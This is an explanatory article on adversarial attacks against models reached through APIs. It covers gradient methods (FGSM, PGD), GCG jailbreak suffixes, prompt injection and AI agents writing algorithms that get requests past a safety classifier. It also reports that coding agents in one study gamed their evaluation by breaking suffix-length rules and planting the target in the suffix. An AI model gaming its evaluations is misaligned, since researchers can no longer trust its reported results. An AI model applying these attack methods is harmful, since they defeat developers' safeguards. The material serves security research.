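# Adversarial attacks on AI models behind an API: what hiding the weights prevents and what it does not

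## What does an attacker see when a model is behind an API?

An adversarial attack on an AI model is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail, such as by mislabeling a picture, giving help it should refuse, or revealing something private. Many of the strongest attacks begin with a complete copy of the model, because the attacker can use its internal numbers to work out which changes to an input will do the most damage. Most people who use a leading commercial model don't have a copy. The model runs on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send an input to another and get an output back. An attacker who is only a customer has to work from the outputs the API returns.

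### Weights, loss and gradients

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI built in 2019, had 1.5 billion of them. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. To train the model, engineers define a loss, a number that is high when the output is far from the wanted one, and a program adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the loss.

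An attacker can turn this around, keeping the weights fixed and changing the input. A toy spam filter is enough to show the idea. Suppose the filter gives each message the score

score = 2 × (count of "prize") + 1.5 × (count of "claim") − 1 × (count of "meeting") − 0.3 × (count of "Tuesday")

and blocks anything above 3. A message with "claim" and "prize" in it scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. If the sender adds the word "meeting", the score drops to 2.5 and the message goes through, although any human reader would still recognize it as spam.

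The spammer's loss is the score, which the spammer wants to lower. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each part of the input changes. For this filter, it is the list of weights: 2, 1.5, −1, −0.3. Anyone who can read the weights can see that adding "meeting" lowers the score more than three times as much as adding "Tuesday". In a large neural network, the gradient is different for every input, and computing it means working backward through all the layers, which requires the weights. Hiding the weights therefore prevents an attacker from computing the gradient this way.

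### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The altered spam message is an adversarial example: an input that someone has changed, often slightly, so that a model gives the output the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for the field, currently *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Vassilev and colleagues date the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters like this one to 2004. Adversarial images came later and made the subject famous. Their examples include stop signs that image classifiers misclassified as speed limit signs, and an experiment in which researchers evaded a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs, though a driver would have read the signs correctly.

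"Slightly" has a clear meaning for images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text is made of discrete words, so it can't be changed by such tiny amounts, and swapping a word may change what the sentence means. Vassilev and colleagues name these as the main difficulties of applying the idea to language.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, if a school sets up an AI homework tutor to give hints and never full solutions, a pupil who finds a wording that makes it write out the whole solution has jailbroken it. People write some jailbreaks themselves, in ordinary sentences. Others are produced by the same kind of optimization as the doctored road signs, and those are also adversarial examples.

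Prompt injection involves a third party. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize a web page that contains text, invisible to human visitors, telling any AI model to recommend a particular toaster. If the summary then recommends the toaster, the model has followed the page's author against the user's wishes. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that an attacker typed into a form. They use the term "prompt injection" more broadly and call the toaster example indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override instructions that the application's designer placed before the conversation.

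### Threat models

Whether a model is secure depends on the attacker, so any claim that it is secure needs a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and budget.

Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' goals into breaking a system's availability, corrupting its outputs, and extracting private information. For generative models they add a fourth, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce. Jailbreaks mostly serve this goal. An attack on a classifier is called targeted if it aims for one chosen label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

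Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the model, from white-box to black-box. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including the training data. But an attacker needs only the weights and the architecture (the plan of how the model's layers fit together) to compute gradients, and "white-box access" commonly means access to just those two. Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial model. Researchers study it anyway because a defense that withstands the best-informed attacker should also withstand those who know less. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box cases fall in between, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but lacks the weights.

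An attacker's budget includes money, time and computing power, and against an API it also includes queries. Each query costs a little and passes through the operator's systems. Vassilev and colleagues say the main challenge in creating adversarial examples with black-box access is reducing the number of queries.

A threat model can also assume that attackers are more sophisticated than they are. In a study described by NIST, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords, had marked as uncertain. A manual analysis found no sign of gradient optimization. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images.

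### Four levels of access

APIs differ a good deal in what they reveal about the model behind them. Suppose someone sends a language model the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is".

An attacker who has the weights can compute the probability of every token in the vocabulary, every intermediate value in every layer, and the gradient of any loss they choose.

One level down, the API returns the answer along with some probabilities, usually as logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. A logprob of −0.05 for "Paris" corresponds to a probability of about 95%. If the attacker changes a word in the prompt and the logprob moves to −0.07, the probability has fallen to about 93%. The answer is still "Paris", but the attacker has learned that the change made that answer less likely. In the spam example, this is like seeing the score. The sender can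 see that adding "Tuesday" to the blocked message helped, because the score drops from 3.5 to 3.2.

With text only, the attacker gets "Paris" both times, and the small shift is invisible.

The lowest level of feedback is a bare allow or block. A spam filter gives a sender at most this, and sometimes not reliably. A safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful, may also give no more than this. If adding "Tuesday" lowers a message's spam score from 3.5 to 3.2, the spammer now learns nothing, because the message bounces at both scores. Only a change that moves the score across the threshold gives the spammer any information. An attacker on a commercial chatbot may get two levels of feedback at once, text from the model and a bare block from the classifier in front of it.

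According to their current documentation, the main commercial APIs mostly offer their strongest models at the text-only level. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says a request can ask for up to 20 of the likeliest tokens at each position with their log probabilities, but support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log probabilities only if they set the model's "reasoning effort", the amount of work it does before answering, to "none". GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes there as the most intelligent of the family, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the "none" option, so they return text without probabilities. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do have it, so an attacker should still be able to get log probabilities from them.

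Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software development kit (SDK). According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the API ignores any request for logprobs in these calls and always leaves the logprobs field empty.

The evidence on Google is thinner. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* taught developers to print logprobs, but according to a forum thread, the company later stopped returning them for newer models. In the thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, reported that logprobs worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models, and asked whether this was a bug. The reply was that the system was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. The thread does not establish whether Gemini 4 models return them. Google made the most capable of those models, Gemini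 4 Argon, generally available on October 13, 2026.

An API that returns only text may not return all the text the model writes. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Anthropic does not return Claude's through the compatibility route. Developers also have less control than before over temperature, which sets how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At a low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time. OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting whenever reasoning is on, and Anthropic returns an error for any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. This probably makes it harder for an attacker to learn from comparing the answers to two slightly different prompts, since some of the difference will be due to chance.

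Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on the customer's own data. This service does not fit on the ladder because customers change the weights without seeing them. Vassilev and colleagues class both public fine-tuning APIs and downloadable weights as forms of "model control".

### How API-only release became normal

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training code and its training data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to concern that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, spam and phishing.

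OpenAI then began what it called a staged release. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million weights, up from 117 million, and shared the 762 million and 1.5 billion versions with selected partners who were studying the consequences. The company did not expect secrecy to last. It wrote that some researchers could reproduce the results, but that the delay would give the AI community time to discuss the implications. It eventually published all the weights after seeing no significant misuse.

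OpenAI instead sold access to GPT-3, a much more capable successor. When it launched its API in June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the models. Revenue would pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone but bigger companies could benefit if they were published. An API would also let the company respond to misuse by narrowing or withdrawing access, which is impossible once others have downloaded the weights. OpenAI said this approach "feels inherently safer". In practice, this meant reviewing each application before it went live and cutting off customers who used the models for harassment, spam or deception.

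OpenAI's reasons did not include resistance to gradient attacks. Neither the 2019 announcement nor the comment that OpenAI (2024) sent to the US government about both decisions mentions it. OpenAI probably knew about gradient attacks on neural networks, since researchers had been publishing them since 2013. It more likely left them out because its early models offered little to attack in this way. The danger OpenAI described was people using the model as it was. GPT-2 was a plain next-word predictor with no trained refusals, so a spammer could get spam out of it without a jailbreak.

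By 2024 OpenAI did have refusals and filters to protect, and it pointed out that a malicious user who has a model's weights can often remove the safeguards. Doing so alters the user's own copy of the model, whereas a gradient attack computes an input and leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI again said its APIs let it monitor use and intervene. Its example was an operation with Microsoft against state-backed hackers who had been using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the company argued, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with OpenAI.

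## How do attackers use gradients when they hold the weights?

The spammer in the toy example got past the filter with one word because the filter had only four weights and one of them was strongly negative. An image classifier has far more inputs. A 224 × 224 pixel color picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Usually no single input matters much, but an attacker who has the gradient can change all of them at once, each by an amount too small to see, so that nearly every change pushes the model's output in the same direction.

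### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Call the image x, and suppose the attacker adds a small change δᵢ to each input i. Write gᵢ for the gradient at that input. An attacker who wants any wrong label can take the loss used in training and try to raise it. For small changes, the new loss is approximately

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This is a linear approximation. It treats the slope at x as if it were the slope everywhere nearby.

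Now suppose no input may change by more than ε. The terms in the sum don't affect each other, so the attacker can maximize each one separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best change is +ε, and where it is negative, the best change is −ε. In one line,

δ = ε × sign(g)

and the loss rises by about ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because it takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the label they want and steps the other way, to lower it.

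To see how much the signs matter, suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 inputs, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker changes each input by 2/255, or two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. If each change has the same sign as its weight, every input adds 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.000078, to the score, and together they add about 11.8. In a logistic classifier, which converts scores to probabilities, that shift can raise a label's probability from 0.3% to 99.7%.

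With random signs, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so random changes move the score by about 388 × 0.000078, or 0.03. An attacker who knows the signs can move the score about 388 times as far with changes of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a neural network on randomly changed images protected it far less than training it on adversarial examples. Their network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples they made for it. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate about the same, at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another. Training on adversarial examples lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

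The method worked on other models too. A simpler digit classifier misclassified 99.9% of its adversarial examples, and a network for small color photographs misclassified 87%. The changes to the digits were large, at a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits. Changing each input value by 0.007 was enough to alter the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave to a full-size photograph.

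Larger images let the attacker shift the model's score further, but by less than Goodfellow and colleagues first estimated. They reasoned that the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, provided the weights keep the same average size. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that engineers normally start training with smaller weights when a layer has more inputs, so that signals keep about the same strength from layer to layer. With these smaller weights, the shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs. An image twice as wide and twice as high has four times as many inputs, so the attacker can move the score about twice as far. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this square-root growth for untrained networks of most common designs. In their experiments the pattern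 persisted after training, though it weakened when they penalized large gradients.

Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that neural networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. The evidence for this is mixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term accounted for most of the damage in practice, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and rejected it. Many networks are made of linear pieces, with a constant slope inside each piece and a new slope across each border. The paper found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, and tended to cross more than a path in a random direction. The two findings may be compatible, because the slope can change at every border while most of its signs stay the same, and the attack uses only the signs.

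### Many steps: projected gradient descent

If the slope changes along the way, one long step in the direction that looked best at the start is a crude attack. An attacker can take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point and repeat. The complication is that many short steps could add up to a visible change, so after each one the attacker pulls every input back to within ε of its original value. That operation is a projection, and the method is projected gradient descent:

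x(t+1) = project[ x(t) + α × sign(g at x(t)) ]

Here α is the step size and t counts the steps. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 and may move by at most 2, with a step size of 1. Two upward steps take it to 102. A third would take it to 103, so the projection returns it to 102. If the sign of the gradient has flipped by the third step, the pixel moves down to 101 instead. The version in *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of standard attacks, first adds random noise within the allowed range, so separate runs start from different points.

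In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made an existing multistep attack, projected gradient descent, the standard test for image classifiers. In their formulation, the attacker looks for the change within the limit that raises the loss most, and the defender looks for weights that keep even this worst loss low. They trained such a network by attacking each training image with projected gradient descent and training on the result.

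Projected gradient descent may not find the worst change, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks and the attack could stop at a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at many peaks that were far apart but nearly the same height, and no run found an exceptionally high one. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than projected gradient descent. This evidence comes from small images and modest networks, and it does not rule out a higher peak that gradients seldom lead to.

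Repeating the gradient step makes the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack, and it correctly classified 87.3% of small color photographs when they were unaltered. A single gradient-sign step cut its accuracy to 56.1%, seven smaller steps to 50.0%, and twenty to 45.8%. Their digit classifier was more resistant, with 95.6% accuracy against one step and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. A digit classifier without the special training fell from 99.2% to 6.4% after one step. When the allowed changes were large, networks trained only on single-step attacks showed no resistance to the repeated attack, so testing with single steps alone would have misled a defender.

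### Why text is harder

None of this carries over directly to language models, because an attacker can't add 2/255 to a word. A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, its embedding. Someone with the weights can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers and nudge them, but the result will almost never match the embedding of a real token, and a user can only enter real tokens. Replacing the nudged numbers with the nearest token's embedding may undo the attack, since that embedding can be far away.

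In June 2023, attacks on text were still weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two existing methods, allowing each up to 30 tokens to make a model produce toxic words. The better one succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but at best 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chatbot with some safety training. The failures on Vicuna were poor evidence of safety, because the existing attacks also failed in test cases where brute-force search had already found a successful input. Models that accept pictures as well as text were easy to attack by changing the pictures' pixels with older methods. Carlini and colleagues guessed that better text attacks would eventually work as well, and one appeared the following month.

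### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix, typically 20 tokens long, that usually looks like gibberish. GCG then improves the suffix by replacing one token at a time.

The attacker first needs a loss. GCG uses one that targets the opening of the reply, a short phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. A model that has begun this way usually goes on to comply, a tendency Carlini and colleagues had already seen with toxic text. The phrase restates the request because a suffix could otherwise succeed by changing the subject, so that the model agrees to do something harmless. For the homework tutor that should give only hints, the attacker could target the full solution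 instead, but a loss based on one exact wording would penalize every other wording of that solution and would apply to only one homework question.

If the wanted opening consists of tokens t₁ to t_H, the loss is

loss = −log p(t₁ | prompt) − log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | prompt, t₁, …, t_H₋₁)

where "prompt" includes the suffix. Researchers call this a token-forcing loss. Suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The model would write all three with probability 0.04, and the loss is 3.2. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.4, the chance of the whole opening rises to 0.16 and the loss falls to 1.8. The model doesn't have to generate anything for the attacker to compute this. The attacker feeds in the prompt together with the wanted opening, and one forward pass gives the probability of every token in it.

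The attacker must next decide which token to replace, and with what. Llama 2, one of the models Zou and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With 20 positions, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single substitutions (counting those that leave a token unchanged), and testing them all would take 640,000 forward passes for a single improvement. The gradient lets the attacker estimate the effect of every substitution with far less computation.

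To get it, the attacker represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers in which the token's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this list by the embedding table picks out the token's embedding, exactly as looking it up would. The difference is that a multiplication has a gradient and a lookup doesn't, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain. By the chain rule, which *TAO-Attack* (2026) writes out, the gradient for token v at a given position is

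g(v) = (gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position) · (embedding of v)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Replacing the current token u with v should change the loss by about g(v) − g(u). One backward pass gives the embedding gradients at all 20 positions, and multiplying them by the embedding table fills in all 640,000 estimates.

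These estimates come from the same linear approximation as the fast gradient sign method, but here it is much less reliable. A pixel moves by 2/255, while a token swap jumps from one embedding to another with nothing in between. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, and measures the real loss before choosing. Each round has four steps:

1. Run one backward pass and, at each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients. This leaves 5,120 substitutions.
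2. Pick 512 of them at random.
3. Run the model forward on each of the 512 altered suffixes and compute the exact loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again.

Zou and colleagues used these settings when comparing GCG with earlier methods. They ran it for 500 rounds, which took 500 backward passes and 256,000 forward evaluations. Testing every substitution in every round would have taken 320 million forward evaluations, and even that would not have covered all of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes.

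Later work has looked more closely at the shortlist. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that a linear approximation is most accurate close to the starting point, and that GCG makes up for poor estimates by testing large batches. *TAO-Attack* identifies a more specific flaw, which is that GCG can rank a token highly because it is far away, even when its direction is worse. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the gradient at some position is (−2, 1). Moving to token P changes the embedding by (1, −0.5), exactly the direction in which the loss falls fastest, for an estimated drop of 2.5. Moving to token Q changes it by (3, 2), which is 60 degrees off that direction, but the estimated drop is 4 because Q is more than three times as far away. GCG ranks Q higher, although Q's estimate is probably less reliable. *TAO-Attack* ranks candidates by direction first and then by distance, and reports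 higher success rates in fewer rounds.

The shortlist assumes that a token's gradient predicts how the loss will change if that token is swapped in, as Cardoso and colleagues point out. The exact evaluation makes GCG less dependent on this assumption, because if a promising swap turns out to raise the loss, GCG chooses a better one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a prediction of the gradient and keeps the rest of GCG unchanged, arguing that an imperfect gradient is good enough when the true loss decides the final choice.

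GCG did much better than earlier methods. In the hardest test, the attacker had to make a model output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded for 88% of strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt, the best earlier method. Both methods use gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, then test the same number of them exactly in each round. AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tries replacements only there, while GCG spreads its tests over all 20 positions. Two other methods optimized continuous stand-ins for tokens and produced no exact strings on either model.

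Zou and colleagues also looked for universal suffixes, which would work on many requests. They summed the gradients and losses for 25 harmful requests, adding each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On 100 requests not used in the search, a single suffix succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 84% against Llama 2. Oddly, the Llama 2 figure is higher than the 56% that GCG achieved when it optimized a separate suffix for each request. Suffixes optimized on several open models at once also worked on some commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen.

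### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of variations on GCG, and AI agents now write new ones. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave a coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 published attack methods with their results, and access to a computing cluster. The agent read the results, wrote a new optimization algorithm to search for attack text, ran it, checked the score and tried again, for about 100 experiments. It did not write any attack text itself. Every algorithm had the same compute budget.

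In the main experiment, the programs had to force a model to output ten tokens chosen at random. This tests the optimizer alone, because there is no refusal to overcome and no meaning to exploit. The agent worked on three models of about seven billion weights each, moving to the next when progress stalled. For comparison, the researchers tuned the 25 best published methods with Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, running 100 trials on each. Claude beat the best of these results on its sixth experiment, and its 82nd version reached a loss about ten times lower.

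The researchers then tried the new algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that the agent had never worked on. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) had trained this model to resist indirect prompt injection. They started with Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, planted stray instructions in the data that accompanied ordinary requests, and trained the model to prefer an answer to the user over an answer to the stray instruction. In their own tests, GCG succeeded 98.1% of the time on the original model and 47.1% on the defended one. Chen and colleagues wrote that the model remained vulnerable to strong attacks and that prompt injection was not solved.

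*Claudini* tested it on 50 ordinary instructions, where the attacker tried to make the model output one fixed word instead of doing what the user asked. The best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded on 82%. The best algorithms that Claude wrote succeeded on all of them, as did the best from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model running in the same loop. GPT-5.5's best reached 92%. Each attack was limited to 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, enough for a model of this size to read about seven million tokens. The two papers ran different tests, so the 47.1% and the 82% are not directly comparable, but anyone could have tuned and used the earlier methods behind the 82%. A defender who tested only with standard attacks on standard settings could easily have overestimated the model's security.

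In a separate experiment, the agent directly attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI. Its best algorithm got up to 80% of 40 dangerous requests past the classifier, compared with 48% for the best published method.

Most of the improvement came from recombining known methods and adjusting their settings. For example, the 82nd version builds on a published method called ADC, which starts with a blend of tokens at each position and gradually forces each blend toward a single token. ADC belongs to the same family as the continuous methods that had failed completely in 2023. Claude added a published technique for rescaling gradients inside the model, merged two of its own variants, and then adjusted the settings over dozens of versions. The few new ideas were mostly ways to help a search that had stopped improving, such as replacing some tokens at random.

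Claude needed the library to do well. With only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. *Claudini* suggests that Claude's methods may lack deeper novelty because the setup let it learn only from complete attack runs, and treats the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to game the evaluation, for instance by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed and by starting each search from the previous best answer. GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the random target, so it could place the target inside the suffix at the start. The researchers excluded that version from the main comparison. Tests on unseen targets exposed some of the gaming, because Claude's tricks did not help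 there. The gains were also uneven across models. The 82nd version tied with a related version for the lowest average loss across five models, but it did slightly worse than the original GCG on Llama-2-7B, even though it was developed partly on that model.

*Claudini* notes that its new attacks work only with white-box access. An attacker facing an API would have to estimate gradients from repeated queries, which is much less efficient. The paper's comparison of published methods gives a rough idea of how much gradients help when every method gets the same amount of computation. Before any tuning, GCG reached an average loss of 4.4 on the random-token task, while the four methods listed as gradient-free reached between 10.5 and 15.7. However, the task puts those four at a disadvantage. Some of them normally rely on a carefully written prompt or on feedback from a model that judges the replies,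 and the researchers removed both to compare the optimizers alone.

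## What exactly does an API take away?

### Why an outsider can't compute the gradient

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it gets from the layer before. The chain rule of calculus gives the rate at which the final score changes with an input by multiplying the layers' rates of change along each path from the input to the score, then adding the products.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show what this requires. Suppose

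h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁)

score = 3h₁ + 4h₂

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, h₁ is 5. The second unit is off because 2 − 3 is negative, so h₂ is 0 and the score is 15. Raising x₂ a little lowers h₁ by the same amount and leaves h₂ at 0, so the score changes at a rate of 3 × (−1) = −3. If h₂ had been on, it would have added 4 × 2 = 8 to that rate, making it +5. An attacker who wrongly assumed h₂ was on would therefore push x₂ in the wrong direction.

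The gradient therefore depends on both the weights and the intermediate values for this particular input. Someone who has the weights can compute the intermediate values by running the network. An API customer has neither and sees only the output, 15, which is consistent with any gradient. For example, a model with score = 5x₁ also gives 15 at this point, but its score doesn't depend on x₂.

A chatbot's API adds a second break after the last layer. The network computes probabilities that change smoothly with its internal numbers, but the API returns a token drawn from those probabilities. The token has no useful slope, because a small change to the internal numbers either leaves "Paris" as it was or replaces it with a different word. Attackers who have the weights avoid this problem by using the probabilities directly, as GCG does.

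An outsider who gets only text could try to estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times. In the earlier example, changing a word lowered the probability of "Paris" from 95% to 93%. The outsider would need about 1,100 answers to each version of the prompt for that difference to be twice its standard error. This method fails if the model always picks the most likely token, because every answer to both prompts will be "Paris".

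### The price of estimating it

Someone who has the weights can get a gradient with little computation. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard method, of which the backpropagation used in training is a special case. The software runs the function forward, stores the intermediate values, and then works backward from the output. Getting the whole gradient takes less than six times as many operations as running the function once, and typically two to three times as many, however many inputs there are.

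Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* puts the compute for a backward pass in training at about twice that of a forward pass, so the two together take about as much as three forward passes. Roughly half of the backward work goes into gradients for the weights. An attacker who keeps the weights fixed can skip that half, so an attack step probably takes closer to two forward passes' worth of compute. For a 224 × 224 color picture, that step gives the attacker the rate of change of the model's output with respect to each of the 150,528 input values.

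Now suppose the attacker has only an API that returns the score. The obvious approach is to change one input by a small amount h and see what happens:

gᵢ ≈ (score with input i raised by h − original score) / h

Estimating one gradient by finite differences takes one query for the original picture and one for each input, or 150,529 queries. Twenty steps of projected gradient descent would take about three million queries. If a query cost a tenth of a cent, the attacker would pay about $150 per gradient and $3,000 to attack one picture. With the weights, the same twenty gradients take about as much computation as running the model 40 times.

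Baydin and colleagues timed finite differences and the backward method on a formula from physics. With one input, finite differences were slightly faster. With 50 inputs, finite differences took as long as 28.6 evaluations of the formula, while the backward method took as long as about two.

Finite differences are also less accurate. If h is too large, the slope changes between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding hides the difference between their scores. Rounding could be a serious obstacle on an API. In the linear model from the previous section, where every weight has size 0.01, changing one pixel value by 2/255 moves the score by 0.000078 and the probability by at most 0.00002. An API that rounded probabilities to four decimal places would usually return the same number before and after the change. Practical attacks get around much of this by changing many inputs at once,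 often in random directions.

### Limits on any search without gradients

A cleverer method than finite differences might need far fewer queries. Mathematicians have studied how few are possible, typically by counting the queries an algorithm needs to find a point where a function of d inputs is within ε of its lowest value.

The best-understood functions are convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) showed in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* that an algorithm using pairs of function values needs about d/ε² steps on these functions, while one using gradients needs about 1/ε². They also proved that no algorithm limited to function values can do better in general, apart from constant or logarithmic factors. Using more values per step doesn't remove the factor of d from the total number of queries.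 With about d values per step, an algorithm progresses as quickly as it would with the gradient, but each step takes about d queries.

This result assumes that both values in a pair share the same noise, so much of it cancels when the algorithm subtracts one from the other. If the algorithm gets only one value before the noise changes, it needs at least d²/ε² queries in the worst case. An API that samples a new answer for each query is probably closer to this case.

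Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, also studied the effect of noise on optimizing strongly convex functions, which are bowls with no flat parts. Reducing the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many queries with noisy gradients, and about a hundred times as many with noisy values. An algorithm that was told only which of two points was lower, and was sometimes told wrong, could improve at the same rate as one that saw the noisy values.

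Two proofs from July 2026 show that, for convex functions, noise is not the only reason optimization takes more queries without gradients. This had long been unclear because an exact value has endlessly many digits and could in principle carry information about many inputs at once. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that even with exact values, optimization takes about d times as many queries as it would with gradients, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even for algorithms that make random choices. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) proves the high-accuracy case for deterministic algorithms. Kerger credits the solution to an AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Pro, and verified the bound in the proof checker Lean.

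The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the closest result to an actual attack is one for nonconvex functions, which came in October. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (Xia and Yuan, 2026) considers smooth functions with any number of valleys and the more modest goal of finding a point where the slope is at most ε. It proves that an algorithm can't, in general, learn the useful directions once and then reuse them all the way down. The factor of d multiplies the entire number of queries, which scales as d/ε² with exact values and d/ε⁴ with noisy ones, provided d is large enough compared with 1/ε².

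Even with d = 150,528, these theorems don't rule out attacks through an API, because they concern the worst case. The proofs use functions built to hide which directions decrease them, and an algorithm that knows almost nothing about the function in advance. Someone attacking an image classifier knows a good deal about how such models behave and may own a similar one to use as a surrogate. The attacker also needs only an input on the wrong side of the decision boundary, not the lowest possible loss.

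A rough gradient can be enough for that. In the linear example, an attacker who knows every sign can move the score by 11.8. An attacker who gets only 60% of the signs right moves 60% of the inputs the right way and 40% the wrong way, which leaves a fifth of the full effect, or about 2.4. That is still enough to raise a label's probability from 24% to 76%. The theorems are best read as describing what an attack requires when the attacker has nothing else to go on.

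### How much can one reply reveal?

Information theory measures how much a reply can tell an attacker. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a classifier with 1,000 labels that stores each probability in 32 bits, the ceilings are:

| Reply | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 probabilities | 32,000 bits |
| One probability | 32 bits |
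| The top label only | about 10 bits |
| Allow or block | 1 bit |

Most replies carry much less useful information. If a filter blocks 99% of an attacker's attempts, the attacker can nearly always predict the answer, so each answer carries only 0.08 bits on average. To get close to a full bit per answer, the attacker has to query inputs near the boundary between allowed and blocked, where the answer is hard to predict. The fast gradient sign method uses 150,528 signs, so even at a full bit per answer, learning an arbitrary pattern of signs from allow-or-block answers would take at least 150,528 queries.

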